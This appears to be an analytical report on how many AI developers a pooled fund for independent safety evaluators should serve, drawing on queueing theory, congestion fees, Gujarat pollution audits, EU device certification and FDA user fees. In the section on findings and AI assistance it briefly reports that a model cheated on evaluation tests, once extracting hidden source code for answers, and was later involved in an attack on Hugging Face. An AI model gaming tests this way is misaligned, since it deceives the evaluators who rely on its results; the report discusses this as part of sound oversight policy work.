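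Many of the remaining benefits go to people outside the pool. In September, METR's president gave senators evidence about the Hugging Face attack and patterns of risk across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A developer can read published findings without joining the pool, so it has little reason to join for them, even though its absence makes the findings less complete.

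### Whether coverage makes membership more valuable

One more company adds more to some findings about the industry than to others. An evaluator needs only one example to show that some developer's agents have deceived their users, but it has to check every developer to show that none uses neuralese, so it can't establish that until the last company joins. For claims like the second, the value of each new member rises as the pool fills up, whereas the savings on fees from each new member shrink.

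METR's exercise covered only four companies. It left out two of the six signatories of the White House accord, xAI and Nvidia, as well as the Chinese developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, but METR ran those tests after release and without the developers' involvement, so it could not see how the developers used their models internally.

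Published theory is of limited help here. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that might each pause their AI programmes and check on each other. How much each gains from cooperating rather than racing limits what it will give up for verification. The model is fixed at two governments, so it gives no reason to think that a tenth developer would make a pool more valuable to the other nine.

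*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* offers a closer match, though it is not about AI verification. It models institutions that jointly train a system for detecting violations. In this 2026 model, each institution benefits as more join, but each new member adds less than the last. Members also bear compliance costs and the risk of leaks, so the group has to reach a minimum size before it can hold together. It may break up if the most valuable institutions leave, and the proposed remedy is to credit each institution for what it adds to detection. An AI pool could break up in a similar way, because the developer with the most advanced models has the most to teach the others and probably the most to lose from a leak.

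In the worked example, the best pool size depends on whether the gains run out. Suppose the evaluators learn enough from each additional member to make every developer's evaluation worth another $100,000 a year, however large the pool gets. The pool size that maximizes average benefit then rises only from six members to seven, but the size that maximizes total benefit rises from 15 to 21, because each newcomer benefits so many others.

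Now suppose that evaluators have learned all they can from members by the time the fifth joins, and that these lessons make each evaluation worth $2 million more. The pool size that maximizes average benefit stays at six, because a seventh developer has nothing new to teach. The size that maximizes total benefit still rises, to eighteen, because each new member gets the better evaluation. This holds only for lessons that the evaluators keep for members.

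### Independence from any one developer

An evaluator with one paying customer can hardly afford to lose it. If members pay equal shares, each provides half the evaluator's income in a pool of two, a quarter in a pool of four and a tenth in a pool of ten. The first few members therefore do the most to reduce the evaluator's dependence on any one of them.

An evaluator can diversify its funding more easily than its access. If OpenAI stopped giving METR access, Google's models could not substitute for OpenAI's in its research. Adding members to the pool does not make losing any one member's access less harmful. METR acknowledged that, because of this dependence, the need for good working relationships influenced the design of the joint exercise. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially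 relevant.

Having many customers doesn't make an evaluator strict, either, if they all want leniency. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required certain industrial plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. One audit team could take up to fifteen plants a year, so an auditor could have many customers without depending on any one of them.

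The audits were still poor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that 29% of the readings under this system falsely showed a plant as meeting the standard. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were therefore presumably inventing some of the readings. An auditor with a reputation for strictness risked losing every customer, so having fifteen customers gave it little protection.

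Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues called these repeat visits "backchecks".
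- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The improvement held when the researchers compared the work of firms that audited under both systems at once, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest auditors. The plants also cut their emissions by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

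The researchers introduced the changes as a package and could not separate their effects experimentally, so the trial cannot show that pooling works. They did have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also argued that the parts depended on one another. Without the repeat readings, a plant could have bribed its auditor and undone the effect of better pay, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business if auditors had not been assigned at random.

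The central pool was not much like a club, because the researchers raised the money for the study and the plants did not share the bill. No one varied the number of plants in the pool, so the trial cannot show whether ten members are better than five. It does support taking the choice of auditor and the payment away from the company under audit, and then checking the auditor's work. A fund with three contributors could do that about as well as one with thirty, as long as no contributor could choose its own evaluator or withhold the fee.

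Brundage and colleagues have called for urgent work on payment models that make AI auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Gujarat's approach would be difficult to copy in full because the 42 audit firms in the trial's first year were all certified for the same job, whereas Apollo and Goodfire do quite different work and could not simply replace each other. A larger pool might help by bringing in enough money to support several evaluators with similar skills.

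Gujarat could also compel plants to take part. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, and in 2015 the state extended random assignment statewide, using software to choose the auditors. A developer that disliked its evaluator, however, could leave a voluntary pool. Backchecks would not need that much compulsion, since a second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the first one's tests with the developer's permission. But they would take up even more of the evaluators' working time, which is already in short supply.

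## How crowding lowers the quality of evaluations

In the summer of 2026 METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, but was still short of people. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money to grow, but that too few people had the right skills. The METR researcher Neev Parikh added that the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

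In a blunter statement, quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* (2026), Barnes describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. These groups also have to build new tests and respond to developers' safety claims.

An organisation that is recruiting has a reason to stress how short-handed it is, but nonprofits don't usually offer half a million dollars for jobs they can easily fill. METR's salaries are close to those at AI companies, but it has no shares to offer. Some people move anyway, including Benton, who was about to join METR when writing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). None of this measures how much worse an evaluation gets when the evaluators take on another developer, which is the figure a cap would depend on.

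### Days, computing power and connections

Evaluators are also short of time, computing power and access to models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they had only days to study a model before its release, where they had once had weeks. Larger security tests needed so much computing power that they were becoming too expensive. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model, and they reached its request limit before they could finish a thorough evaluation.

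All of these shortages make evaluations shallower, but capping the number of developers would relieve only some of them. For example, the shared connection gets crowded when several evaluators test the same developer's model. The developer could solve this by raising the limit or giving each evaluator a separate connection, but removing a rival company from the pool would not free any space. If companies embed several evaluators each, as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) urges, they will also need to provide more connections.

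Crowding limits computing power only when evaluators pay for it themselves, because they then have to divide their budget among all the models they test.

Harder tests are also expensive to build, and a cap would leave fewer developers to share the cost. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. The new version would require models to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, buying twenty flaws for a test would cost $1–2 million.

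Adding developers clearly uses up evaluators' staff time, and embedded work takes a great deal of it. When METR tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked for three weeks, or six person-weeks. They found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is about a hundred person-weeks.

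METR's team at Anthropic also has six people. If every developer needed that many, METR's 25 or so technical staff could cover four developers, but only one person would be left to build tests, study industry trends and answer governments' questions, so three developers would be a more realistic maximum. Evaluators can lend each other staff, as Redwood did for the monitoring test, but only if the lender has people to spare.

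### Why delays rise suddenly

In the earlier worked example, each new member reduced the value of everyone's evaluation by the same amount. But queues stay short while a team has plenty of spare capacity, then lengthen quickly as it approaches its limit.

Suppose a team works on one evaluation at a time and can finish 12 a year, so that each takes a month on average. (These figures are invented too.) In the simplest model of a queue, the average time in years from a request to the finished evaluation is

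1/(capacity − demand),

with capacity and demand both in evaluations a year.

| Requests a year | Share of the team's time in use | Average time from request to result | Part of that spent waiting to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 9 | 75% | 4 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 83% | 6 months | 5 months |
| 11 | 92% | 12 months | 11 months |

Going from six requests a year to nine adds two months to the average. Going from ten to eleven adds six months, and every developer waits longer, including longtime members of the pool. At twelve requests a year, the formula gives no finite average because the queue keeps growing.

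This happens even though the team can finish twelve evaluations a year, because it cannot save up idle time. If nobody wants an evaluation in March, the team can't spend March on one that a developer will request in June. A team that gets six requests a year has six months' worth of spare time each year to catch up after a busy spell, while a team that gets eleven has only one month's worth.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that the length of an evaluation also varies randomly, with many short ones and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the team takes requests in order, that nobody withdraws a request, and that the queue has been running long enough for the average delay to settle. That last assumption matters near the limit. At eleven requests a year, a queue that started empty would take many years to reach an average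 delay of twelve months. A new pool would therefore have shorter delays at first and might wrongly conclude that it had room for more members.

Most of the delay comes from randomness in when requests arrive and how long evaluations take. If requests arrived exactly a month apart and every evaluation took exactly a month, the team could handle twelve a year and nobody would wait. If evaluations took exactly a month but requests still arrived at random, at eleven requests a year the average wait to start would halve, from 11 months to 5.5. A pool could therefore cut delays by booking evaluations in advance and standardising their length, without turning anyone away.

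Queues also change the best size for a pool. Suppose again that the team costs $12 million a year and that an immediate evaluation would be worth $10 million to each developer. Each developer now requests one evaluation a year, and each month between the request and the result costs it half a million dollars. With n members, the net benefit to each, in millions of dollars, is

10 − 6/(12 − n) − 12/n.

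Average benefit now peaks at seven members, who get about 7.1 each. Total benefit peaks at 60, with nine members. In the earlier example the peaks were at six and fifteen members, so the disagreement between Buchanan and Ng matters much less here, but exceeding the limit matters more. A tenth member lowers the total only to 58, but an eleventh lowers it to 32. The eleventh would still want to join, because it would gain 2.9.

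### When the release date is fixed

Evaluation is voluntary, so a developer facing a year-long queue would probably release its model without waiting. Crowding therefore reduces the work evaluators do on each model without causing a delay that people would notice.

Six evaluators with four weeks before a release would have 24 person-weeks. If they need four person-weeks to adapt their tests to each developer's systems, they have 20 left for testing when only one developer is releasing a model. If two developers release at the same time, each gets eight person-weeks of testing. If three do, each gets four. Tripling the number of developers cuts the testing of each model by four-fifths, because the evaluators have to divide their time and repeat the preparation for every developer.

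Developers notice a late report more easily than a shallow one. If crowding makes reports shallower rather than later, the pool's members might keep admitting newcomers long after an equally harmful delay would have led them to object.

Yearly totals can hide this problem. A team with six requests a year and a capacity of twelve is idle half the year, but it will still do hurried work if three of the six arrive in the same month. Rival developers have a commercial reason to release models close together, so the queue formula's assumption that requests arrive at random is probably too optimistic.

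Evaluators can avoid these peaks if they stop tying their work to releases. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for judging the risk from misalignment. METR prefers them because it thinks they give better evidence, but they are also easier to schedule. An evaluator could visit one company in January and another in March, regardless of what either was about to release.

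More frequent assessments would use up the time that better scheduling saved. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least once a quarter. For the six companies that signed the White House accord, that would mean at least 24 reports a year. If each report took as much work as one evaluation in the queue example, three developers would overwhelm the team. A quarterly update should take less work than a fresh evaluation, but staff on a continuous assessment never become free for another developer. A cap based only on the number of companies would not account for this, because two developers under continuous assessment may need more of the evaluators' time than eight tested once a year.

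### The backlog in European medical devices

The European Union has had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Before selling most medical devices there, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has authorised to check such products. A 2017 regulation tightened the requirements and gave manufacturers until May 2024 to replace certificates issued under the old rules. The notified bodies also had to qualify again, and only 36 had done so by the end of 2022.

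The European Commission told health ministers in December 2022 that by October manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Getting a certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. About 17,000 old certificates were still due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Because manufacturers all had the same deadline, demand would have peaked just before it even if the notified bodies had had enough staff for an average year.

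Lawmakers relieved the pressure mainly by extending the deadline. In March 2023 they gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September, so it could not simply put the work off. More notified bodies also qualified, bringing the total to about fifty by the end of 2024, and nobody capped the number of manufacturers.

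Manufacturers also caused some of the delay. The notified bodies complained that many sent incomplete applications, which took longer to check. An AI evaluator can have the same trouble when a developer is slow to hand over records, and a smaller pool would not make the developer hand them over faster.

Spreading out the deadlines worked in Europe because they were legally binding. Without a valid certificate, a manufacturer could not sell its device, so the backlog threatened hospitals with shortages and lawmakers had to act. An AI developer can release a model that evaluators have barely examined, and its customers may notice nothing wrong. Crowding among AI evaluators would therefore put much less pressure on anyone to fix it.

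### Whether access matters more than staff

A cap would achieve little if evaluators had enough staff but developers were unwilling to let them in. In 2024, METR was already too small to promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, but it considered companies' willingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity. It thought this was especially true for work that needed little labour, such as commenting on a company's testing plans or having one METR employee observe how the company worked.

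Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, also regarded access as a serious constraint when it invited proposals for work on evaluations in early 2025, and expected tighter security to make it worse. In July 2026, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side", and that short testing periods, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all seemed to follow from that.

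That argument is persuasive for the testing periods and the connections, since developers control both, but it does not explain the shortage of skilled people. It also fits poorly with Barnes's statement that companies were asking for more assessments than METR could carry out.

The agreements of autumn 2026 have changed the balance between access and staffing, though not in the same way everywhere. At Anthropic, METR now has roughly the kind of access it wanted in 2024, and six people are using it, rather than the single observer METR once imagined. Better access has made the staff shortage worse because evaluators have much more to examine.

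Access still limits Apollo's work at OpenAI more than staffing does, so sending six more people would not help much. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly so much that Apollo could not determine whether the models would act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

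Transluce also needs OpenAI's permission for any further access it requests during its six weeks. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This should give outsiders some of the best evidence so far on how often limited access hinders evaluations. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, so the present limits may not last.

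Evaluators need both time and access, and having plenty of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Suppose a team divides 96 weeks of work equally among eight developers, giving each 12 weeks, but one opens so few records that the team can do only ten weeks of useful work there. Cutting the pool to six developers would give each 16 weeks but would not improve this developer's evaluation. If the developer later opened enough records for 30 weeks of work, the team could use all 16 weeks and would still need more, so a cap becomes more useful as developers become more open.

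A cap might also encourage openness, if evaluators gave the limited places to the developers that offered the best access. Apollo went ahead at OpenAI even though the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. If other developers had been waiting for the same six people, Apollo could have bargained harder or walked away. But this would work only on developers that wanted a place. A reluctant developer could blame its lack of outside evaluation on the pool being full.

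METR considered a version of this problem in 2024. If a company agreed to regular evaluations and METR lacked the staff to do some of them, METR expected to say publicly that the missed evaluations were its own fault and that nobody should hold them against the company. A capped pool could do the same by publishing the names of the developers it turns away. Developers that never applied could not then claim that the pool had no room for them.

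Neither staff nor access helps if a developer does not act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated repeatedly on difficult tests, once extracting hidden source code to find the right answers. According to 金融界, METR sent OpenAI a report before the release. In July the model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Because METR had seen a warning sign in the time it had, it is hard to argue that a less crowded schedule would have prevented the attack.

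## Charging for access or adding evaluators instead of capping membership

A membership cap limits who joins a pool, but crowding depends on how much of the evaluators' time each member uses. A cap gives members no reason to ask for less time, because an extra week is free.

Instead of capping membership, the pool could charge a congestion fee, which equals the harm one more user does to the others. Berglas and Pines derived the right price for each use of a crowded facility as the cost of serving the user plus the cost of the crowding that use imposes on everyone else. The rate is the same for all users, even if their tastes differ. A developer with a dozen models would pay more than a developer with one, but only because it used more weeks of the evaluators' time.

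In the worked example with one team of evaluators, total benefit was highest with fifteen members. As before, the figures for imaginary pools in this section are invented. A flat fee of $4.8 million would produce that membership without a cap. The fifteenth developer would join because it would get an evaluation worth $5.0 million, but a sixteenth would stay out because it would get one worth $4.7 million.

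The fifteen members would pay $72 million in total for a team that costs $12 million. Each would gain only $0.2 million after the fee, compared with $4.2 million if membership were capped and they split the bill equally. The total benefit is the same either way, but under the fee nearly all of it goes to whoever collects the fee. Members would therefore prefer the cap unless they got a refund, and an equal refund to every member would attract the sixteenth developer again. The pool would do better to spend the surplus on hiring more evaluators.

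### Why people join queues too readily

Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, worked out how a fee should operate when crowding takes the form of delay. Customers arrive at random at a single service point, see how many people are in line, and either join or leave for good. Service is worth R to each of them, and each unit of time in line costs C. If the average service takes 1/μ and there are i people ahead, joining is worth

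R − (i + 1)C/μ,

and a self-interested customer joins unless this is negative. Customers take account of their own wait but not of the delay they cause to people who arrive later. Naor pointed out that the line length at which such customers give up does not depend on how many others are on their way, although the harm they do obviously does.

The team in the earlier queue example finishes twelve evaluations a year on average. Suppose it also gets twelve requests a year, an evaluation is worth $10 million, and each month of delay costs the developer $500,000. A developer that found nineteen others in line would expect to wait twenty months, at a cost of $10 million, so it would just be willing to join. Naor's formulas give the following results.

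| Rule | Longest line | Average time to result | Requests lost a year | Total benefit a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 10.5 months | 0.6 | $54 million |
| Limit of five, or a fee of $7.5 million | 5 | 3 months | 2.0 | $85 million |
| The fee that raises the most money, $8 million | 4 | 2.5 months | 2.4 | $84 million |

(Total benefit here leaves out the cost of the team and includes the fees, since somebody receives them.)

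The best rule loses about one and a half more evaluations a year than no rule does, but the remaining developers get their results in less than a third of the time. Naor observed that a manager can achieve this with either a toll or an administrative limit on the length of the line. Naor added that the limit would need careful explanation because it seems to contradict common sense.

Unlike a membership cap, an administrative limit of this kind restricts the number of requests waiting at one time. A developer that the pool turns away in June can try again in September, and in a quiet month anyone can get in. If delay is the problem, this looks clearly better than permanently excluding some developers.

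Naor also proved that a toll collector who maximizes revenue never charges too little and often charges too much. In this example, overcharging matters little because it costs $1 million a year, compared with $31 million for having no fee. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, found that a profit-seeking seller would choose the socially best toll if all customers valued their time equally and the seller could combine a fixed charge with a charge per use. When customers value time differently, the seller's toll can be too high, too low or correct. Yechiali (1971) extended Naor's main result to arrivals that are more regular or less regular than Naor assumed.

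The manager needs to know what an evaluation is worth, what delay costs, how fast the team works and how often requests arrive to calculate the right fee or line length. Buchanan gave up on charging motorists for delay because he thought nobody could measure its cost. But choosing a good membership cap requires most of the same information, and a fee is easier to correct by trial and error. The manager can raise it when the line is long and lower it when evaluators are idle.

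### Putting the riskiest models first

A pool could also serve everyone and decide only the order. Suppose two models are waiting for evaluations that take a month each. Until its evaluation is finished, one model creates expected public harm of $5 million a month and the other $1 million. Evaluating the riskier model first leads to $7 million in total expected harm: $5 million from one month of the riskier model and $2 million from two months of the other. The opposite order leads to $11 million.

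Evaluating the riskiest model first can be the wrong rule when evaluations differ in length. For example, one model might cause $6 million of harm a month until it is evaluated, which takes three months, while another causes $3 million a month and takes one month to evaluate. Starting with the riskier model leads to $30 million of total harm, and starting with the quicker evaluation leads to $27 million. The evaluators should rank the jobs by monthly harm divided by months of work, highest first.

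In theory, a market could set the order of evaluations. *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990) derives prices that lead users to choose the volume and priority that maximise the value of the whole system. Calculating these prices requires each type of user's cost of delay, typical job length and demand. But what developers will pay for priority depends on their own costs of delay. A developer hurrying to match a rival's release would buy first place, while one with a dangerous model in internal use might be content to wait.

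To protect the public, a pool would therefore have to estimate each model's risk before evaluating it. Quick automated tests could provide a rough ranking, as could simple facts about use, such as whether a developer lets its agents run for days without supervision. When asked about use, developers would have a reason to understate the risk if a high rating led to closer scrutiny, or to overstate it if they wanted to be evaluated sooner.

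### Fees that discourage useful tests

A congestion fee makes developers pay for the harm they do to other members but does not credit them for benefits to people outside the pool. Suppose each evaluation in the queue example also prevents $6 million in expected harm to the public. The best limit on the line then rises from five to seven, and the matching fee falls from $7.5 million to $6.5 million. The public benefit justifies a lower fee, but some fee is still needed because each developer in line delays the next.

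The fee has a more serious drawback when developers value evaluations differently. A company that expects an embarrassing result will value an evaluation at less than $10 million and will be the first to leave when the price goes up, even though its model may be the one the public most needs tested. Charging by the week would also make a shallow evaluation cheaper than a thorough one.

Naor recognised that when the value of being served depends on how much traffic there is, the manager should sometimes pay customers to join rather than charge them a toll. This might apply if evaluators learn from one developer how to test another and have time to spare.

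The pool could charge each developer a fixed fee regardless of use, so that developers would have no financial reason to ask for less testing. The fee would not shorten the line, so the pool would also need a priority rule or more evaluators.

### Adding teams

So far the number of evaluators has been fixed. Now suppose that the pool can hire s teams at $12 million each, and that crowding depends on the number of developers per team. Each developer's net benefit, in millions of dollars, is then

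10 − n/(3s) − 12s/n.

n and s appear only as the ratio n/s. Writing r for this ratio gives 10 − r/3 − 12/r, which is the formula from the original example with r in place of n. Its value is highest when r is 6, or six developers per team, however many developers there are.

| Developers | Teams | Developers per team | Net benefit, each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
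| 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 6 | 6.0 |

Ten developers gain 6.0 each with 1.67 teams, as much as six developers gain with one. If the pool can hire only whole teams, it loses little by rounding up to two. Buchanan and Ng's disagreement also no longer arises, because every developer can join without making the others worse off. If returns are constant, so that twice as many teams cost twice as much and serve twice as many developers equally well, the theory determines the ratio of developers to evaluators but not the number of members.

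The congestion fee now covers the cost of the teams. With ten developers and 1.67 teams, an eleventh developer would cost each of the ten $0.2 million in extra crowding, or $2 million in total, so each developer's fee is $2 million. Ten developers therefore pay $20 million, the cost of 1.67 teams, and six would pay $12 million, the cost of one team.

Herbert Mohring and Mitchell Harwitz established this result for highways in 1962. If congestion depends on traffic per lane and every lane costs the same, tolls that charge drivers for the congestion they cause will exactly cover the cost of a road of the best size. Eitan Berglas brought charges per visit into club theory in the 1970s, and Berglas and Pines later put clubs and roads in one model. They proved that fees that keep crowding at the right level fall short of a facility's cost when too few people share it and exceed the cost when too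 many do. A pool's manager could use this to guide hiring. Fifteen developers sharing one team paid six times what the team cost, a strong sign that the pool needed more evaluators.

Constant returns are an approximation. If a pool must spend $5 million a year building tests regardless of its size, it still does best with six developers per team, but each developer's share of that $5 million falls as membership grows. The fees of $2 million would cover only the teams, so members or donors would have to pay the $5 million separately.

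A larger pool also shortens delays, even when the ratio of requests to teams stays the same. In the earlier queue example, a team that could finish twelve requests a year received ten, and the average delay was six months. If two such teams share one waiting list and receive twenty requests a year, the average delay falls to a little over three months, because one team can take the next job while the other is stuck on a long one. Both effects make a large pool with many evaluators better than several small pools.

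### When hiring is slow

The example no longer holds if the second team costs much more than the first, which is likely when few people have the skills. With ten developers and one team, a second team would reduce crowding costs by $16.7 million in total, so the pool should hire it at $12 million but not at $24 million. With fifteen developers, the second team would be worth $37.5 million, so its cost would have to more than triple from $12 million before excluding developers made more sense than hiring.

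METR has had more trouble finding people than finding money, and higher salaries mostly move skilled staff between employers until somebody trains new ones. Training takes time from people who are already too busy. If six experienced evaluators take on three newcomers, and each newcomer takes up a third of an experienced person's time for a year, the team's capacity falls from six people to five that year, then rises to nine. A pool that hired only when its queue became intolerable would make the queue longer at first.

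New evaluators might also have to wait for permission to work, even once they are fully trained. Some tests of biological or cyber risks may need staff with government security clearance, and a pool cannot pay to speed up the background checks. Developers can cause similar delays by reserving the right to approve evaluators, as OpenAI does with the people Transluce sends.

### How much of the work AI could do

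AI might add capacity faster than training could. If it let every team do twice as much work at the same cost, the best ratio would rise from six developers per team to between eight and nine. It would not double to twelve, because members would want to use some of the added capacity for better evaluations. Each developer's net benefit would rise from 6.0 to about 7.2.

AI may not even double evaluators' output. If they spend half their time building and running tests and the other half interviewing staff and interpreting results, AI that built and ran the tests instantly and for free would at most double their output, because people would still have to do the interviews and interpretation.

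METR's 2026 exercise with four companies suggests that AI agents could help more with some parts of evaluation than with others. The agents were much better at software projects whose progress was easy to check than at strategic judgement. Much of the work of building a test suite is software of this kind, but deciding whether a company's monitoring would catch a rogue agent is harder to check and depends more on judgement.

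Evaluators would also have to use some of the time their AI assistants save them to check the assistants' work. An agent that cheats when taking a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, might also cheat when writing or grading one.

Better models need harder tests. If AI also helps developers produce models faster, evaluators could automate much of their work and still fall behind. A developer that stopped giving METR free use of its models would reduce the evaluators' capacity as well as their access. AI assistance probably raises the number of developers a team can serve, but this evidence doesn't show by how much, so a pool would be unwise to admit members in the expectation of a large gain.

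### What happened when drug companies paid for reviews

The United States has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, which provides a long test of fees and hiring as a remedy for delay. In fiscal year 2026 an application that requires clinical data costs $4,682,003, and a company also pays $442,213 a year for each approved product that qualifies, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. (The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides which drugs companies may sell.)

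According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency pools the money from these charges, which are "not a fee for service". It aims to raise 80% from the annual charges and only 20% from applications, so these are not really congestion fees. When submissions increase for a sustained period, a formula raises the total so that the agency can hire more reviewers. Like the rule in the variable-team example, this policy is meant to keep staff in proportion to work without limiting the number of companies.

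The average FDA drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* shows that the agency met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal year 2024. Each goal requires it to finish at least 90% of a type of submission on time.

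The fees alone cannot explain the faster reviews, because the rules changed too. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* found that at least two pivotal trials (the main studies of whether a drug works) supported 80.6% of new approvals in 1995–1997 but only 52.8% in 2015–2017. Some of the extra speed may have come from accepting less evidence. The time from permission to begin human trials to approval stayed at about eight years throughout, so faster reviews did not shorten the whole process.

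In return for the fees, the FDA promised to meet deadlines, currently ten months for most new drugs and six months for "priority" drugs that improve on existing treatments. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then bunched just before the deadline. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to gain approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals had not peaked this way before the FDA had deadlines.

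Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also had more safety problems later. Carpenter and colleagues estimated that these drugs had 3.27 times the odds of other drugs of getting a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They suspected that the rush to meet the deadline left reviewers less time to settle warnings and plans for managing risk.

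The FDA disputed this kind of finding from the start. After it criticised an earlier study by Daniel Carpenter in 2008, he corrected some errors but kept his conclusion. In the new figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis contained data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

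The safety effect is therefore plausible but unsettled. If it is real, the deadline probably causes it, not the fee, and an AI pool could charge fees without promising a date. But companies that pay will want something in return, and they can observe speed more easily than thoroughness. The FDA's proposed terms for 2028–2032 would loosen the deadline slightly. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a single three-month extension that the agency could use if an inspection finds manufacturing problems, and an outside assessment of how well first reviews work.

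Fees have also made the FDA more dependent on the companies it reviews. They paid for about half of new drug reviews in 2008 and for roughly three-quarters in fiscal year 2025. By law, the FDA must keep spending a minimum amount of public money on reviews, so that fees add to public funding rather than simply replacing it. A pool could ask its donors to commit to a similar minimum.

A large budget did not guarantee that the FDA could fill its posts. The agency collected $1.458 billion in drug fees in fiscal year 2025 and carried $414 million forward, but its drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts created to handle extra work.

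AI evaluators could not rely on the same income, because drug companies have to pay and AI developers do not. For the same reason, the drug programme is little help in estimating how many developers a fee would drive away.

### A fund tied to spending on AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at about $10–50 million. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the evaluators, so that no developer could reward a lenient one. This is close to the central pool in the Gujarat pollution trial.

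Contributions would grow with investment in AI, so funding would roughly keep pace with the work. Like the ratio in the variable-team example, this approach doesn't require a fixed number of members. A developer's payment would not depend on how much testing it got, so the fund would not discourage developers from asking for more.

Capital spending is an imperfect measure of how much evaluation a developer needs. A developer that rents its data centres may report much less capital spending than one that builds them, even if their models are equally dangerous. It would be fairer to count spending on rented computing too.

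The amount looks large compared with what evaluators can use now. If the six signatories of the White House accord each paid $10–50 million a year, the fund would receive $60–300 million annually, while METR estimated that its three main programmes could make good use of about $15 million in 2026. Unless most of the early money went into training people and building tests, it would mainly raise the salaries of existing evaluators.

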